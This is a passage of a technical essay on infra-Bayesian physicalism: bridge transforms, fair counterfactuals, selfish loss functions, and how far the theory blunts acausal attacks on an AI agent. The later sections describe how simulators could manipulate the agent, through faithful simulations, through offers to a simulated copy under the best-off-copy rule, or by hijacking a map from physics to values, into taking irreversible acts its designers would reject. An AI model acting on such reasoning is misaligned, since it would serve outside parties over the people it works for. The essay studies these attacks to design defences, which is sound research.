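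For example, "the even bits are 0" could branch into "the even bits are 0 and the odd bits alternate" and "the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are all 1". Similarly, one coarse hypothesis could cover both the true world and the simulators' imitation of it, since the two agree on everything so far, and branch where their predictions differ. That might reveal the disagreement before the agent acts on it. But the agent would still need a rule for deciding which branch to believe, and a weighted mixture would again favour the simulators' branch. Kosoy said she was far from a solution and didn't know how to prove that the search wouldn't miss the truth.

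Kosoy and Appel don't rely on worst-case beliefs alone to stop acausal attacks. In the article that introduced infra-Bayesian physicalism, they expect some form of simplicity prior, one of the conditions Kosoy lists for the attack, to persist in infra-Bayesian agents. Their defence removes a different condition, the Cartesian hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan in the 2022 interview that physicalism gives an agent something similar to a better prior. Physicalism also needs the credal sets, because an agent that is certain what every program outputs can't meaningfully ask which programs the universe is running.

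## How can an agent locate itself in the world without a bridge rule?

An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent locates itself by looking for its own program. Its hypotheses describe the whole universe from no particular point of view. The agent knows its own source code, so it can ask whether a universe runs that code and on what inputs. If the universe runs the code on the input "red room", the agent can expect to see a red room. Kosoy gave this outline to Filan, and the theory she and Appel published in 2021 makes it precise. Most of the work goes into defining what it means for a universe to run a program.

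### Hypotheses about physics and computation

Kosoy and Appel begin with a finite list of programs, R, and a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe is an assignment of one output to each program on the list, and Γ (gamma) is the set of all such assignments. With three programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has eight members. Only one is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which. Some programs never halt and so have no output. Kosoy assigns them one anyway, since the agent will never get any evidence about that output.

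The programs can be trivial or enormous. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later restatement and extension of the theory, gives examples ranging from multiplying 7 by 9 to computing how a complete model of someone's brain would respond to a particular experience.

The physical side of a hypothesis is a finite set Φ (phi) of possible states of the universe. Each state covers all of space and time, so it is a complete history. Each hypothesis has its own Φ. One may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people, another in terms of atoms or quantum fields.

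A hypothesis is a joint belief Θ about which computational universe is correct and which physical state is actual. The belief has to be joint because the physical world can depend on what programs output. If a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on the screen must match the program's output. Kosoy calls this dependence entanglement. The agent's prior covers many possible patterns of entanglement, and evidence narrows them down. Each hypothesis needs some bits to describe its pattern, but the description can be about physics in general and need not mention the agent's camera. It is unclear how many bits this would take, because Kosoy and Appel haven't yet defined a simplicity prior for these hypotheses. Kosoy expects something like the oracle-machine construction from the previous section to work.

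Θ is a modified credal set whose members are contributions. A contribution on a set gives each element a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1. A probability distribution is a contribution whose weights add up to exactly 1. Θ must be convex and must contain the limits of its members. If it contains a contribution, it must also contain every contribution that gives each element the same weight or less. At least one member must be a probability distribution. Kosoy and Appel also use loss instead of utility, so the worst case is the highest expected loss, and the agent looks for the policy that minimizes it.

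Contributions make it easy to reason about hypotheticals. To suppose that a program outputs 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no weight to the program outputting anything else. It doesn't rescale them to total 1.

### The bridge transform

Under Kosoy's informal definition, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different for different outputs. For example, if a screen shows 0 when a program outputs 0 and 1 when it outputs 1, the universe runs the program. If the screen stays blank either way, and nothing else in the world depends on the output, the universe may not be running it.

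The bridge transform records this information by adding a set α to each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x. The set contains y and the other computational universes that x doesn't rule out. For example, if 7 × 9 is 63 in every member of α, the universe runs that calculation. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains, if the answer is 16 in one member of α and 42 in another, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody can have typed the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

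A physical state can also reveal something about programs without revealing any program's full output. Suppose the only physical trace of two programs is a light that comes on when their outputs agree. If the light is on, α has two members, one in which both programs output 0 and one in which both output 1.

The formal definition (Definition 1.1 in Kosoy and Appel's article) uses 2^Γ, the set of all subsets of Γ. The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ on triples (y, α, x) that satisfy two conditions:

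- **Membership condition:** θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
- **Swap condition:** for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ(s∗θ)) ∈ Θ.

The formula in the swap condition describes three operations:

- s∗θ moves the weight on each triple (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x). It replaces the computational universe and leaves everything else alone.
- χ deletes the weight on any triple whose new computational universe isn't in α.
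- pr drops α from the triples and adds up the weights of those that now share the same computational universe and physical state.

The remainder must be one of the contributions in the original belief Θ. In other words, if the agent replaces the true computational universe with any other member of α and keeps the physical state fixed, the hypothesis still allows the result.

In the screen example, suppose the output is 0 and the screen shows 0. If α contained both outputs, the agent could swap the output to 1 and keep the screen at 0. The hypothesis rules out that combination, so α can contain only 0, and the universe runs the program. If the screen is blank, the swap gives "output 1, blank screen", which the hypothesis allows, so α may contain both outputs.

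When s leaves every computational universe unchanged, the swap condition implies that θ without α belongs to Θ. Kosoy and Appel also prove the converse, that every member of Θ comes from a member of Br(Θ) in this way. The transform therefore adds information about which computations are running without changing the original beliefs about outputs and physics. They say they justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, and that the intuition about swapping came later.

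### A program that may be running

Real traces of a computation are often ambiguous. Proposition 2.6 covers the simplest case, a single program that outputs 0 or 1, where the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. Suppose the physical state is either A or B, and the probability of A is 0.7 if the program outputs 0 and 0.4 if it outputs 1.

The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, is 0.3. The proposition therefore implies that the program has a probability of at most 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 of being unrealized, meaning that the physical state reveals nothing about its output.

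The proof in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* constructs a contribution that reaches this limit. If the true output is 0, its weights are:

| Output | α | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1}: program unrealized | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0}: program realized | 0.3 | 0 |

The first row contains the overlap between the two distributions, which is the smaller of the two probabilities for each state. The second row contains what is left of the distribution for output 0.

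We can check the swap condition one output at a time. If the output stays at 0, dropping α gives A a weight of 0.7 and B 0.3, which is the hypothesis's own distribution for output 0. If the output changes to 1, the second row disappears because 1 isn't in {0}, and the first row gives A a weight of 0.4 and B 0.3. These add up to only 0.7, but neither is larger than the weight the hypothesis assigns (0.4 for A and 0.6 for B), so Θ contains this contribution. The check would have failed if Θ contained only full probability distributions.

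The first row can't hold any more weight. If A had 0.5 there, changing the output to 1 would leave 0.5 on A, but the hypothesis allows at most 0.4. If B had more than 0.3, it would exceed the limit for output 0.

Proposition 2.5 expresses the same probabilities as a mixture of two processes. With probability 0.7, a process that ignores the program picks A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7. With probability 0.3, the state is A if the program outputs 0 and B if it outputs 1. No such mixture can reproduce the original probabilities for both outputs if the state depends on the program with probability less than 0.3.

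If the two distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and the program may be unrealized with probability 1. If they share no states, the distance is 1 and the universe certainly runs the program.

The distance depends on whether the states differ, not on how much. If a needle points to 0.500 for one output and 0.501 for the other, the universe certainly runs the program. Kosoy and Appel point out that this causes a jump when the physical states form a continuous range. As the two positions move closer together, the universe still certainly runs the program until they coincide, when it may not. This is why their theorem that small changes in a hypothesis cause only small changes in its bridge transform covers only finite sets.

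### Losing the record by mixing hypotheses

Averaging two hypotheses can remove the physical evidence of a program's output. Suppose the physical state is a single bit. Under one hypothesis the bit equals the program's output, and under the other it is the opposite. Each hypothesis on its own implies that the universe runs the program, because anyone who knew which hypothesis was true could read the output from the bit.

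If the two hypotheses have equal weight and nothing in the physical state shows which one is true, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the program outputs. The physical state no longer reveals the output, so the program may be unrealized with probability 1.

An agent with a prior over many hypotheses has to avoid losing information like this. Kosoy and Appel apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, discard the physical states, and only then average the results according to the prior. This also lets the agent average over hypotheses that describe the world in different terms and so have no common set of states. They prove that this gives the same result as combining all the states into one large set, with each state labelled by its hypothesis.

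### Why ordinary probabilities don't work

All these examples assume Knightian uncertainty about what a program outputs. Kosoy says that if a hypothesis is an ordinary probability distribution, the bridge transform treats almost every program as running.

In the simplest case, the agent is certain that the program "2 + 2" outputs 4, so no member of Θ gives any weight to a different output. If α contained a computational universe in which the output was 5, swapping to that universe would produce a contribution that Θ excludes. So α contains only universes in which the output is 4, and the program counts as running whatever the physical world is like.

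Probabilities between 0 and 1 don't solve the problem. Suppose the hypothesis gives outputs 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, and the physical state has nothing to do with the program. The program ought to come out as possibly unrealized. Let w be the total weight that a contribution gives to triples with α = {0, 1}, and let r₀ and r₁ be the weights it gives to triples with α = {0} and α = {1}. Swapping every output to 0 leaves a weight of r₀ + w on output 0, and the hypothesis allows at most one half. Swapping every output to 1 gives the same limit for r₁ + w. Adding the two limits gives

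r₀ + r₁ + 2w ≤ 1, so the total weight r₀ + r₁ + w is at most 1 − w.

A full probability distribution has a total weight of 1, so w must be 0, which means every full distribution in the bridge transform has the program running, even though nothing physical depends on it. With Knightian uncertainty, the limit for each output is 1 instead of one half, so w can be as large as 1.

The agent's reasoning about its own choices also fails. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to lifting its left hand and 0.1 to lifting its right, and either choice would lead to a loss of 0.5. To evaluate "left", it discards the weight on "right" and gets an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For "right", it gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. "Right" looks better only because the agent thought it was unlikely. An act the agent was certain not to take would have no loss, which Kosoy calls "Nirvana". Under complete Knightian uncertainty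 about the act, Θ contains one distribution that gives "left" probability 1 and another that gives "right" probability 1, so both evaluations give 0.5.

The case of "2 + 2" also raises the question of whether it is an objective fact which programs a universe runs. If a hypothesis assumes a fact about computation, the bridge transform treats that fact as physically realized, even though the hypothesis may be only one agent's opinion. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that the agent is part of the physical universe, so if it has learned the fact, the universe now contains a record of it. They argue that another agent who knows the first is a rational physicalist should agree, but they haven't made this argument formal.

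*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* accepts the connection between knowledge and computation and builds it into the definition of a belief about computations. Such a belief can't confidently assign a result to a program unless the universe runs the program. An agent can still know something about the result without a full computation. For example, someone can know that an experience would be unpleasant even if no universe runs a detailed simulation of them having it.

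### Why the agent can't rule a program out

In the example with states A and B, the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.3 and possibly as high as 1. The bridge transform also contains a contribution that gives weight 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, with α = {0} in both cases, and under that contribution the universe certainly runs the program.

Proposition 2.4 shows that this always happens. If a contribution belongs to Br(Θ), it stays there when we replace α with any smaller set that contains the true computational universe. A smaller α means that the physical world reveals more about computations. The agent can therefore be certain that a universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't.

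Kosoy argues that any description of the physical world might leave something out. A hypothesis about tennis balls doesn't include atoms, and the atoms might contain traces of programs that have no visible effect on the balls. Even a description in terms of quantum fields could omit some smaller structure that runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel want the agent to be able to adopt a more detailed description without retracting its conclusions about computations. If it could conclude from the tennis balls that a program wasn't running, examining the atoms might prove it wrong.

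Extra detail doesn't always reveal more computations. Suppose the extra detail is random noise that depends on the programs only through the positions of the tennis balls. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding it doesn't change the agent's conclusions about which computations are running.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the contributions in which the physical world reveals as little as possible. Under this transform, if both outputs of a program lead to the same distribution over physical states, the universe doesn't run the program. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change, but expected it to conflict with moving to more detailed descriptions and so to interfere with learning. Their own version leads to the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can't prefer that a program not run.

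### How the agent finds itself

The agent applies the bridge transform to its own source code G, which takes a history (a sequence of past actions and observations) and outputs the next action. For each history h, the list of programs R includes G(h), the calculation of what the agent would do after h. Kosoy told Filan that knowing one's own source code isn't a problem in theory, because computer scientists know how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

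Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares two possible outputs of G on seeing one, such as "lift the left hand" and "lift the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs G with a red room as input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see it. If the world would be the same, the hypothesis doesn't make that prediction.

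This replaces the bridge rule. The agent works out what it would observe from the way the physical world depends on its code.

A universe can run G on more than one history. If it runs G with a red room as input and also with a green room, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see both, in different branches of its experience. But the theory doesn't count how many times a universe runs G on the same history, and Kosoy doubts that this number is well defined. Two servers running an AI in separate rooms might seem to be two copies of it, and perhaps they still would be in the same room. It is less clear how many copies there are on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires.

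The agent chooses a complete policy in advance instead of updating its beliefs after each observation. Its evidence affects its choices because universes differ in which histories they run it on. Suppose that under one hypothesis the universe runs G only with a red room as input, and under another only with a green room. The agent's planned response to red matters only under the red-room hypothesis, so the agent should plan that response as if that hypothesis were true. For the same reason, it can mostly ignore hypotheses under which it doesn't exist.

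The method can also apply to quantum physics, where it isn't obvious what counts as the physical state. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies it to a toy agent made up of a policy and a memory tape. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. For each policy, the hypothesis uses the Born rule to assign probabilities to the results of each possible measurement, but assumes nothing about how the results of different measurements are correlated. The bridge transform then gives the agent's beliefs about which copies of itself the universe runs, where the copies have different observations on their tapes.

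### Which of its outputs the agent answers for

To compare policies, the agent has to suppose that its code follows each of them in turn. The simplest way is to suppose that G(h) matches the policy for every history h. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive counterfactual and reject it because it makes learning impossible. Someone could run the agent's code with a false memory, and under the naive counterfactual the agent would have to plan what it does in that situation too, so it could never confidently learn from its memories.

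Their alternative is the "fair" counterfactual. The agent answers for its output on a history only if that history meets two requirements:

- The universe ran the agent's code at every earlier step, and the code output the action that the history records.
- Everything that the agent's computer reported in the history is true.

(The theory gives the agent a computer on which it can run other programs.)

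Suppose the agent remembers seeing a red room, lifting its left hand, and then seeing a vault. If a simulator made up the memory of the red room without ever running the agent's code on it, the agent isn't responsible for what it does next, and it treats its own output as part of the outside world. The same is true if the code would really have lifted the right hand. And if the history also includes a false report from the computer that 7 × 9 is 54, the same is true of everything the agent does after that report.

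The agent's experience doesn't have to be physically continuous. When Filan asked about sleep and general anaesthetic, Kosoy replied that neither breaks the sequence of actions and observations, as long as it resumes where it stopped. A simulator who runs the code from its first step also meets the requirements. The fair counterfactual excludes false memories and false reports, but not simulations in general.

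In symbols, let C(π) be the set of all pairs (y, α) that are consistent with policy π under the fair counterfactual. The agent evaluates π as follows:

1. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, discards the physical states, and averages the results according to the prior.
2. It keeps only the contributions that give no weight to pairs outside C(π).
3. It takes the highest expected loss among them.

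The agent then chooses the policy for which this number is lowest. Kosoy and Appel introduced the fair counterfactual to make learning possible, and they describe it as tentative. They have proved that the set C(π) doesn't depend on what π would do after histories in which the agent had already departed from π, but they haven't yet proved that an agent using the fair counterfactual learns well.

### The loss of a selfish agent

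The loss in this calculation depends only on the outputs of programs and on which facts about them the physical world reveals. It can't depend directly on the physical state, because each hypothesis describes physical states in its own terms. The designer could add a rule to translate every kind of physical state into what the agent cares about, but that would be another bridge rule, with the same problems.

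For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, the relevant program is its own code. Kosoy and Appel start with an ordinary Cartesian loss function, which assigns a loss to every complete sequence of actions and observations (they call this a destiny). To convert it into a physicalist loss function, they first find, for each history that the agent experiences, the highest loss among all the destinies that could follow from it. They then take the lowest of these losses.

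Suppose the universe runs two copies of the agent, meaning two runs of its code with different experiences. Each copy runs through a complete destiny, one with a loss of 0.2 and the other with a loss of 0.6. The physicalist loss is 0.2, because the copy with the lower loss determines it. If there is only one copy, and the universe stops running it early, the agent assumes the worst about how its life would have continued. If the possible continuations have losses between 0.1 and 0.9, the physicalist loss is 0.9, even if everything had gone well up to then.

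Kosoy and Appel call this formula somewhat arbitrary. They could have added up the losses of different copies, but thought taking the lowest was less extreme. Whichever formula they choose, the monotonicity principle requires that the loss never rise when the universe runs more computations.

### Recovering ordinary Cartesian evaluation

A Cartesian description is sometimes accurate. For example, a program that plays a board game through a fixed interface has a real boundary between itself and its environment. Kosoy and Appel therefore check that a physicalist agent gives the usual answers in such cases.

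An ordinary infra-Bayesian hypothesis, W, gives a credal set of destinies for every policy. The physicalist version of W treats the agent's responses to different histories as the only programs, so each computational universe is a policy. The physical states are the possible destinies. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy, and W determines how the destiny depends on that policy.

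For every policy, the selfish agent's worst-case expected loss under this physicalist hypothesis equals its worst-case expected loss under W, provided that two conditions hold (Corollary 4.3). First, W must be causal, meaning that what happens can depend on what the agent actually does but not on what it would have done in other circumstances. Second, under W, the agent's computer must never report anything inconsistent with the agent's policy.

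In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy (2021) proves the result by working out which histories the agent experiences. Suppose an agent goes left or right, sees red or green, and then goes left or right again. A policy has to specify five responses: one for the first action, and one for each of the four combinations of first action and colour. There are therefore 32 possible policies. If the actual destiny is "left, red, right", the agent's policy must be to go left at the start, and to go right after going left and seeing red. The other three responses could be either left or right, so eight policies remain possible.

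Those eight policies make up the largest possible α. The swap condition allows all of them because W is causal. In any one environment, the chance of the destiny "left, red, right" under each of the eight policies is the chance of seeing red after going left, so swapping one policy for another while keeping the destiny fixed doesn't change any probabilities.

The universe thus runs the agent's code at the two points the agent reaches and need not run it anywhere else. A history in which the agent saw green doesn't count as experienced, since the eight policies differ on what the agent would do there. A history in which it went right at the start doesn't count either, since all eight policies have it go left. Only the actual destiny and its earlier stages remain, and the best-off-copy rule selects the complete destiny. The physicalist loss therefore equals the ordinary loss of what actually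 happened.

Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent whose computer can run other programs. Suppose one of these programs calculates the hundredth digit of pi, and the agent's reward depends on the digit. The corollary requires that the agent's belief about the digit not depend on its choice of policy, though what happens to the agent may depend on both. The bridge transform may not determine whether the universe runs the digit program, but a selfish agent's loss depends only on the histories it experiences. The physicalist and Cartesian evaluations therefore agree again, provided the computer's reports are consistent with both the policy and the digit.

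The two evaluations can differ if the environment contains simulations of the agent. If the agent uses its computer to simulate itself in another situation, a physicalist agent should expect to experience that situation, while a Cartesian agent expects only what reaches its own sensors. They can also differ if someone predicts the agent's behaviour by simulating it in circumstances that never arise. A selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated history as one of its own experiences, so it may incur the associated loss.

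## Which attacks does this weaken, and which survive?

Simulators who attack a physicalist agent still run its code, so the agent has to count what happens in the simulation among its own possible experiences. Physicalism does change how many bits each hypothesis takes to specify. In the article that introduced the theory, Kosoy and Appel claim that acausal attacks are still possible, but that without bridge rules the malign hypotheses aren't overwhelmingly likely compared with the true one. They argue this informally, without a theorem or figures.

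### The ledger without bridge rules

In the invented figures for Kappa and Mu, the true hypothesis was 550 bits long, with 400 bits for our laws of physics and 150 for the bridge rule. A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule, so the true one is now 400 bits long.

The malign hypothesis used to be 450 bits long, with 350 for the simulators' laws and 100 for the readout and choice of target. It no longer has to specify where to read the observations, because Kappa looks for its own code wherever it runs. It still needs the 350 bits for the laws, plus t bits for whatever else makes that universe run Kappa's code on our history. The odds in its favour are therefore 2^(50−t) to 1.

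| Extra bits (t) | Malign total | True total | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 400 | 2^50 (about 10^15) to 1 for the malign hypothesis |
| 50 | 400 | 400 | Even |
| 100 | 450 | 400 | 2^50 to 1 for the true hypothesis |

Kosoy and Appel give no such table, and this one is only arithmetic on made-up numbers. It assumes that both hypotheses need the same number of bits to describe how program outputs show up in their physics. Nobody can check that assumption until someone defines a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses.

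Even odds are much better than 2^100 to 1, but they wouldn't save Kappa on their own. In the earlier example, the ordinary act was worth 0.8 in the true world and 0 in the malign one, while the attackers' act was worth 0.01 and 1. At even odds, the ordinary act has an expected value of 0.4 and the attackers' act 0.505, so Kappa still obeys the attackers. If the true hypothesis is one bit shorter, the ordinary act has the higher expected value, 0.53 against 0.34.

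Kosoy and Appel don't want Kappa to rely on such a narrow margin. They want the gap to be small enough for a "consensus" algorithm, which acts only where all sufficiently probable hypotheses agree. In an online exchange with Kosoy, a critic granted that dropping bridge rules removes one advantage of malign hypotheses, but doubted that this is enough. He pointed out that consensus algorithms fail once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so the true hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. A lead of 50 bits would be too large by a factor of about a million.

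### Simple places to read and write

The attackers lose the most where they had their main advantage. Appel's *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* describes the Cartesian attack from the attackers' point of view. They look for a simple place to write predictions and a simple place to watch for incoming data, and they commit to answering whenever the data look like observations from a world they want to influence.

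The attackers need a bridge rule too, since they have to work out what the victim's camera will show. But they do this inside their own universe, while looking for the influential points in the target universe. The prior penalizes only the length of the program that starts their universe, so this work doesn't make their hypothesis any longer.

An attacker gains nothing against a physicalist by choosing a simple place to write. A simulation recorded in electron spins has no advantage over one spread untidily across a warehouse of computers, because both run Kappa's code.

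The attackers also can no longer read incoming data, because a physicalist hypothesis describes a complete universe and no data arrive from outside it. This rules out a strategy suggested by a commenter on Appel's post, in which one set of attackers makes predictions for many worlds by reading the data and inferring which world they came from. Attackers can learn what Kappa does by running its code, but they have to produce its observations from their own simulation, and they need a different simulation for each world they want to imitate.

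### Universes with simpler laws

The worrying row of the table is t = 0, so it matters whether simulators could ever achieve t = 0 for our world.

In the Cartesian setting, the malign hypothesis gained its lead by explaining why Kappa saw through one particular camera, a coincidence that Wyeth traced to a gap in the Solomonoff prior. A physicalist Kappa knows from the start that it is a particular program, and the true hypothesis can explain why that program is running, since it describes a world in which engineers evolved and then built Kappa. The question of why it exists is meaningless for a Cartesian agent, because it treats its own existence as an axiom.

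The remaining possibility is that a malign hypothesis explains something about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis doesn't. Kosoy asked her critic what that could be. Her own example was a theory of simulators that accounts for the exact value of the fine-structure constant, because simulators like to simulate that value. An AI that discovered this would have evidence for the simulation that we would also accept, and she thought it would then be rational to reason about the simulators.

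She had argued similarly in an earlier exchange that a simulation hypothesis that compresses our laws must have explanatory power, and that the constants would be very unlikely to fit it unless we were in a simulation. She also argued that either our laws compress strongly inside a malign simulation hypothesis, in which case we are almost certainly in the simulation, or they don't, in which case the malign hypothesis has no large lead. She later marked that passage as wrong.

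Her question works well against simulators whose universe singles out our laws, but not against simulators who imitate a great many worlds, including ours, and explain nothing about our constants. In the Cartesian setting, their hypothesis had to include a pointer to the right simulation, and by Wyeth's count the added complexity cancelled their advantage. A physicalist hypothesis doesn't need the pointer, because Kappa's own code identifies the right simulation without adding complexity. Simulated worlds in which nobody builds Kappa have no bearing on its decisions. So t could be close to 0 even though the simulators' universe doesn't explain why our laws are what they are.

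How much this should worry us depends on how many worlds such simulators can imitate. Appel noted that attackers can only "punch down", from universes with short descriptions to worlds with longer ones, and far fewer universes have short descriptions. One commenter thought this refuted the argument, because there were "too many pigeons and not enough holes".

We can do that count for the physicalist ledger. Suppose that every universe with 350-bit laws contains simulators, and that each of these universes imitates M of the worlds with 400-bit laws, chosen at random. With 2^350 such universes and 2^400 such worlds, any given world has on average M/2^50 imitators. Each imitator outweighs the true hypothesis by 2^50, so the odds averaged over all the worlds are M to 1. If M is 1, about one world in 10^15 faces attackers with a lead of 2^50 and the rest face none. If M is 2^50, a typical world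 has an attacker. (Most simple universes presumably contain no simulators, which lowers these odds in proportion.)

The simulators needn't choose at random, though. Appel expected a world that runs an AIXI-like agent with great influence over the future to attract far more attention than other worlds of the same complexity. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* treats this as the original problem with Solomonoff induction and calls it the "anthropic update". In its example, people ask an inductor to predict the bits that someone will produce after a year of thinking in a sealed room. Simulators can concentrate on strings that people give to an inductor, which by Xu's guesses gains them 30 to 40 bits.

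Physicalism doesn't remove this gain. A physicalist Kappa ignores universes in which it doesn't exist, but it exists under both the true hypothesis and the malign one, so the odds between them stay the same. Kosoy's critic therefore thought the real remedy had to come from decision theory. He argued that an agent should care about the consequences of its policies and use induction only to work those out. Malign hypotheses might then dominate its predictions of its own experiences without dominating what it values. Kosoy replied that her theory roughly does this already, since it has no subjective expectations, only an equation for evaluating whole policies. That is true of the equation, but a selfish agent values only its own experiences, so hypotheses that dominate its predictions of them also dominate what it values.

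The critic also worried about gaps that nobody has noticed, such as a poor choice of programming language for measuring length. Kosoy worried less about these because she expected simulators who benefit from a bias in the prior to have evolved in universes that fit the bias, and so to share it. They would then target worlds that also fit it, so the bias would favour the true hypothesis about as much as theirs.

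### The towel over the camera

A Cartesian agent has to give some weight to the hypothesis that physics changes once a towel covers its camera. If describing the exception takes 30 extra bits, that weight is about a billionth of the weight of ordinary physics.

In a description of the whole universe, the camera is a complicated object with no special role, so a law that made an exception for it would be extremely contrived. Kosoy and Appel estimate the extra description length by considering the agent. A hypothesis that singles out the event "this agent sees black" has to single out the agent, and the simplest way to do that adds roughly the length of the agent's source code to the hypothesis. If Kappa's code compresses to one megabyte, that is 8 million bits, and the weight of the exception falls from 2^−30 to about 2^−8,000,000.

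The same penalty should apply to the bare form of Filan's threat, in which catastrophe follows Kappa's first departure from a certain policy, because adding this clause to the laws of physics requires describing Kappa. A universe with simulators avoids the penalty because its laws don't include a description of Kappa. The inhabitants learn about Kappa by reasoning and then set up the threat themselves. Physicalism thus penalises arbitrary exceptions, but not exceptions that somebody in a simple universe has a motive to create.

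### False memories and faithful simulations

A simulator can fool an agent with little computation by starting the simulation just before the decision, with an invented past already in the agent's memory. The fair counterfactual defeats this attack because it counts only what Kappa does after a history that the universe actually ran it through. It also defeats simulators who falsify the results on Kappa's computer.

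So the simulators have to run Kappa from its first observation and correctly carry out every calculation it requests. This takes more computing time but adds no bits to their hypothesis, so a prior that ignores running time doesn't penalize it.

It may also take less time than it appears to, because the fair counterfactual doesn't require one unbroken run. Simulators who have run Kappa faithfully up to the crucial moment can save its state and start as many branches from there as they like, and Kappa is responsible for its actions in all of them.

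A faithful simulation of this kind is the attack that survives. Kappa has the same history in the simulation as in the real world until the simulators intervene. It accepts responsibility for its actions in both, and only the bit count and the effects of its policy determine which matters more.

### Hijacking the map from physics to values

Simulators can also attack the agent's goals. Suppose the designers of a paperclip maximizer required every hypothesis to include a map from its own physical states to arrangements of paperclips. This map would be another bridge rule, and Kosoy and Appel point out that simulators could use the smallest features of their own universe to encode a description of the target world in terms of paperclips, so that a very short map would extract it. The towel problem would also return. Once a hypothesis defines paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that the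 fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

This is why Kosoy and Appel define values on computations. Their paperclip maximizer has one model of physics, in which "paperclip" is defined, and its goal is for the universe to run the computations that simulate this model with many paperclips in it. The definition is part of the loss function and is the same under every hypothesis, so the simulators have no map to shorten.

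A physicalist agent therefore values a simulated paperclip as much as any other. When Filan pressed her, Kosoy accepted that such an agent can't prefer a quantum universe that simulates a classical one to a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. This means Mu no longer has to deceive Kappa about where Kappa is. It can instead offer to run computations that Kappa values in exchange for a favour in our universe, and Kappa would count those computations as real.

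Kosoy uses the term "acausal bargaining" for deals between agents who can't communicate. In her example, an agent that likes apples lives in a universe better suited to bananas, and an agent that likes bananas lives in one better suited to apples. Each can work out that the other exists and grow the fruit the other likes. She noticed that acausal attacks have a similar structure, and suggested that a decision theory that blocks such bargains might block the attacks too. Whether a trade on Mu's terms would count as an attack depends on whether Kappa's designers would have agreed to it.

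Designers may have reasons to bring a bridge rule back. Kosoy has sketched a "transcartesian" agent, whose loss depends on what its human user does and observes, so every hypothesis has to locate the user. Such an agent can come to believe a simulation hypothesis that an ordinary physicalist agent would find unlikely. Kosoy doesn't count this as an alignment problem, because the user would find the hypothesis compelling too. But their agreement wouldn't help if they were both wrong and the AI had already done something irreversible.

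### Copies and leverage

A physicalist agent doesn't count how many times a universe runs its code on the same history, so arguments that rely on the number of simulations don't work on it. These include Matolcsi's Oracle story and Wei Dai's trillion copies of Predictoria.

Running the agent on many different histories mostly hurts the simulators. Kappa averages its loss over the hypotheses by weight, so a hypothesis can influence the choice of policy only if Kappa's loss under that hypothesis depends on the policy. The hypothesis's influence is its weight times the difference in loss between policies.

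Suppose Kappa can press button A or button B, and then sees either a reward or nothing. Its loss is 0 if it sees the reward and 1 if it doesn't. In the true world, only A brings the reward. In a second universe, somebody runs Kappa's code on every possible sequence of observations, so whichever button Kappa presses there, one copy sees the reward and another sees nothing. Under Kosoy and Appel's proposed selfish loss, the best-off copy determines the result, so the loss in the second universe is 0 for both buttons. That universe therefore doesn't affect Kappa's choice, even if its laws are 50 bits simpler than the true world's, and Kappa presses A.

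Kosoy and Appel say that hypotheses with too many copies to have any predictive power are "typically" suppressed in this way. They explain in a footnote that such hypotheses keep their influence if the loss depends only on the agent's actions and not on what it observes. In the example, suppose the loss were 0 for pressing B and 1 for pressing A, whatever followed. The choice of button would then affect the loss as much in the universe that runs Kappa on everything as in any other. Kosoy and Appel consider such loss functions contrived.

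This suppression offsets a lead of 2^50 only if the difference that Kappa's policy makes in the malign universe is at least about 10^15 times smaller than in the true one. A universe that runs Kappa on everything easily meets this condition. Simulators who imitate many worlds may not, because few of those worlds contain Kappa. If they run its code only on our history and a handful of others, they keep their influence over Kappa.

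The best-off-copy rule also gives simulators something to exploit. Suppose that one universe contains both the original Kappa and a faithful simulation of it, and that Kappa knows this. The simulators promise the simulated copy a perfect life if it takes the irreversible act they want, and otherwise they will switch it off. The losses in this invented case are:

| Act | Original | Simulated copy | Physicalist loss (best-off copy) |
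|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 1 (switched off) | 0.2 |
| Attackers' | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Kappa takes the action the attackers want because its loss function counts only the copy that does best. It does this even though it is not mistaken about where it is and foresees that the original will suffer. The simulators don't need to be in a simpler universe, or even a different one, as long as Kappa believes that they exist and will keep their promise.

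Threats work less well under the same rule. The 1 in the top row doesn't affect the outcome because the original is doing better than that. Simulators who rely on threats therefore have to control every copy in the universe. Kosoy and Appel hope to use this in problems where a predictor simulates the agent to predict its choice. If the predictor then stops its simulations, the stopped copies are not the best-off ones, so the agent can ignore them.

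A designer who replaced the rule would have to check how easily a simulator could get the agent to cooperate under any new rule by treating a single copy of the agent well.

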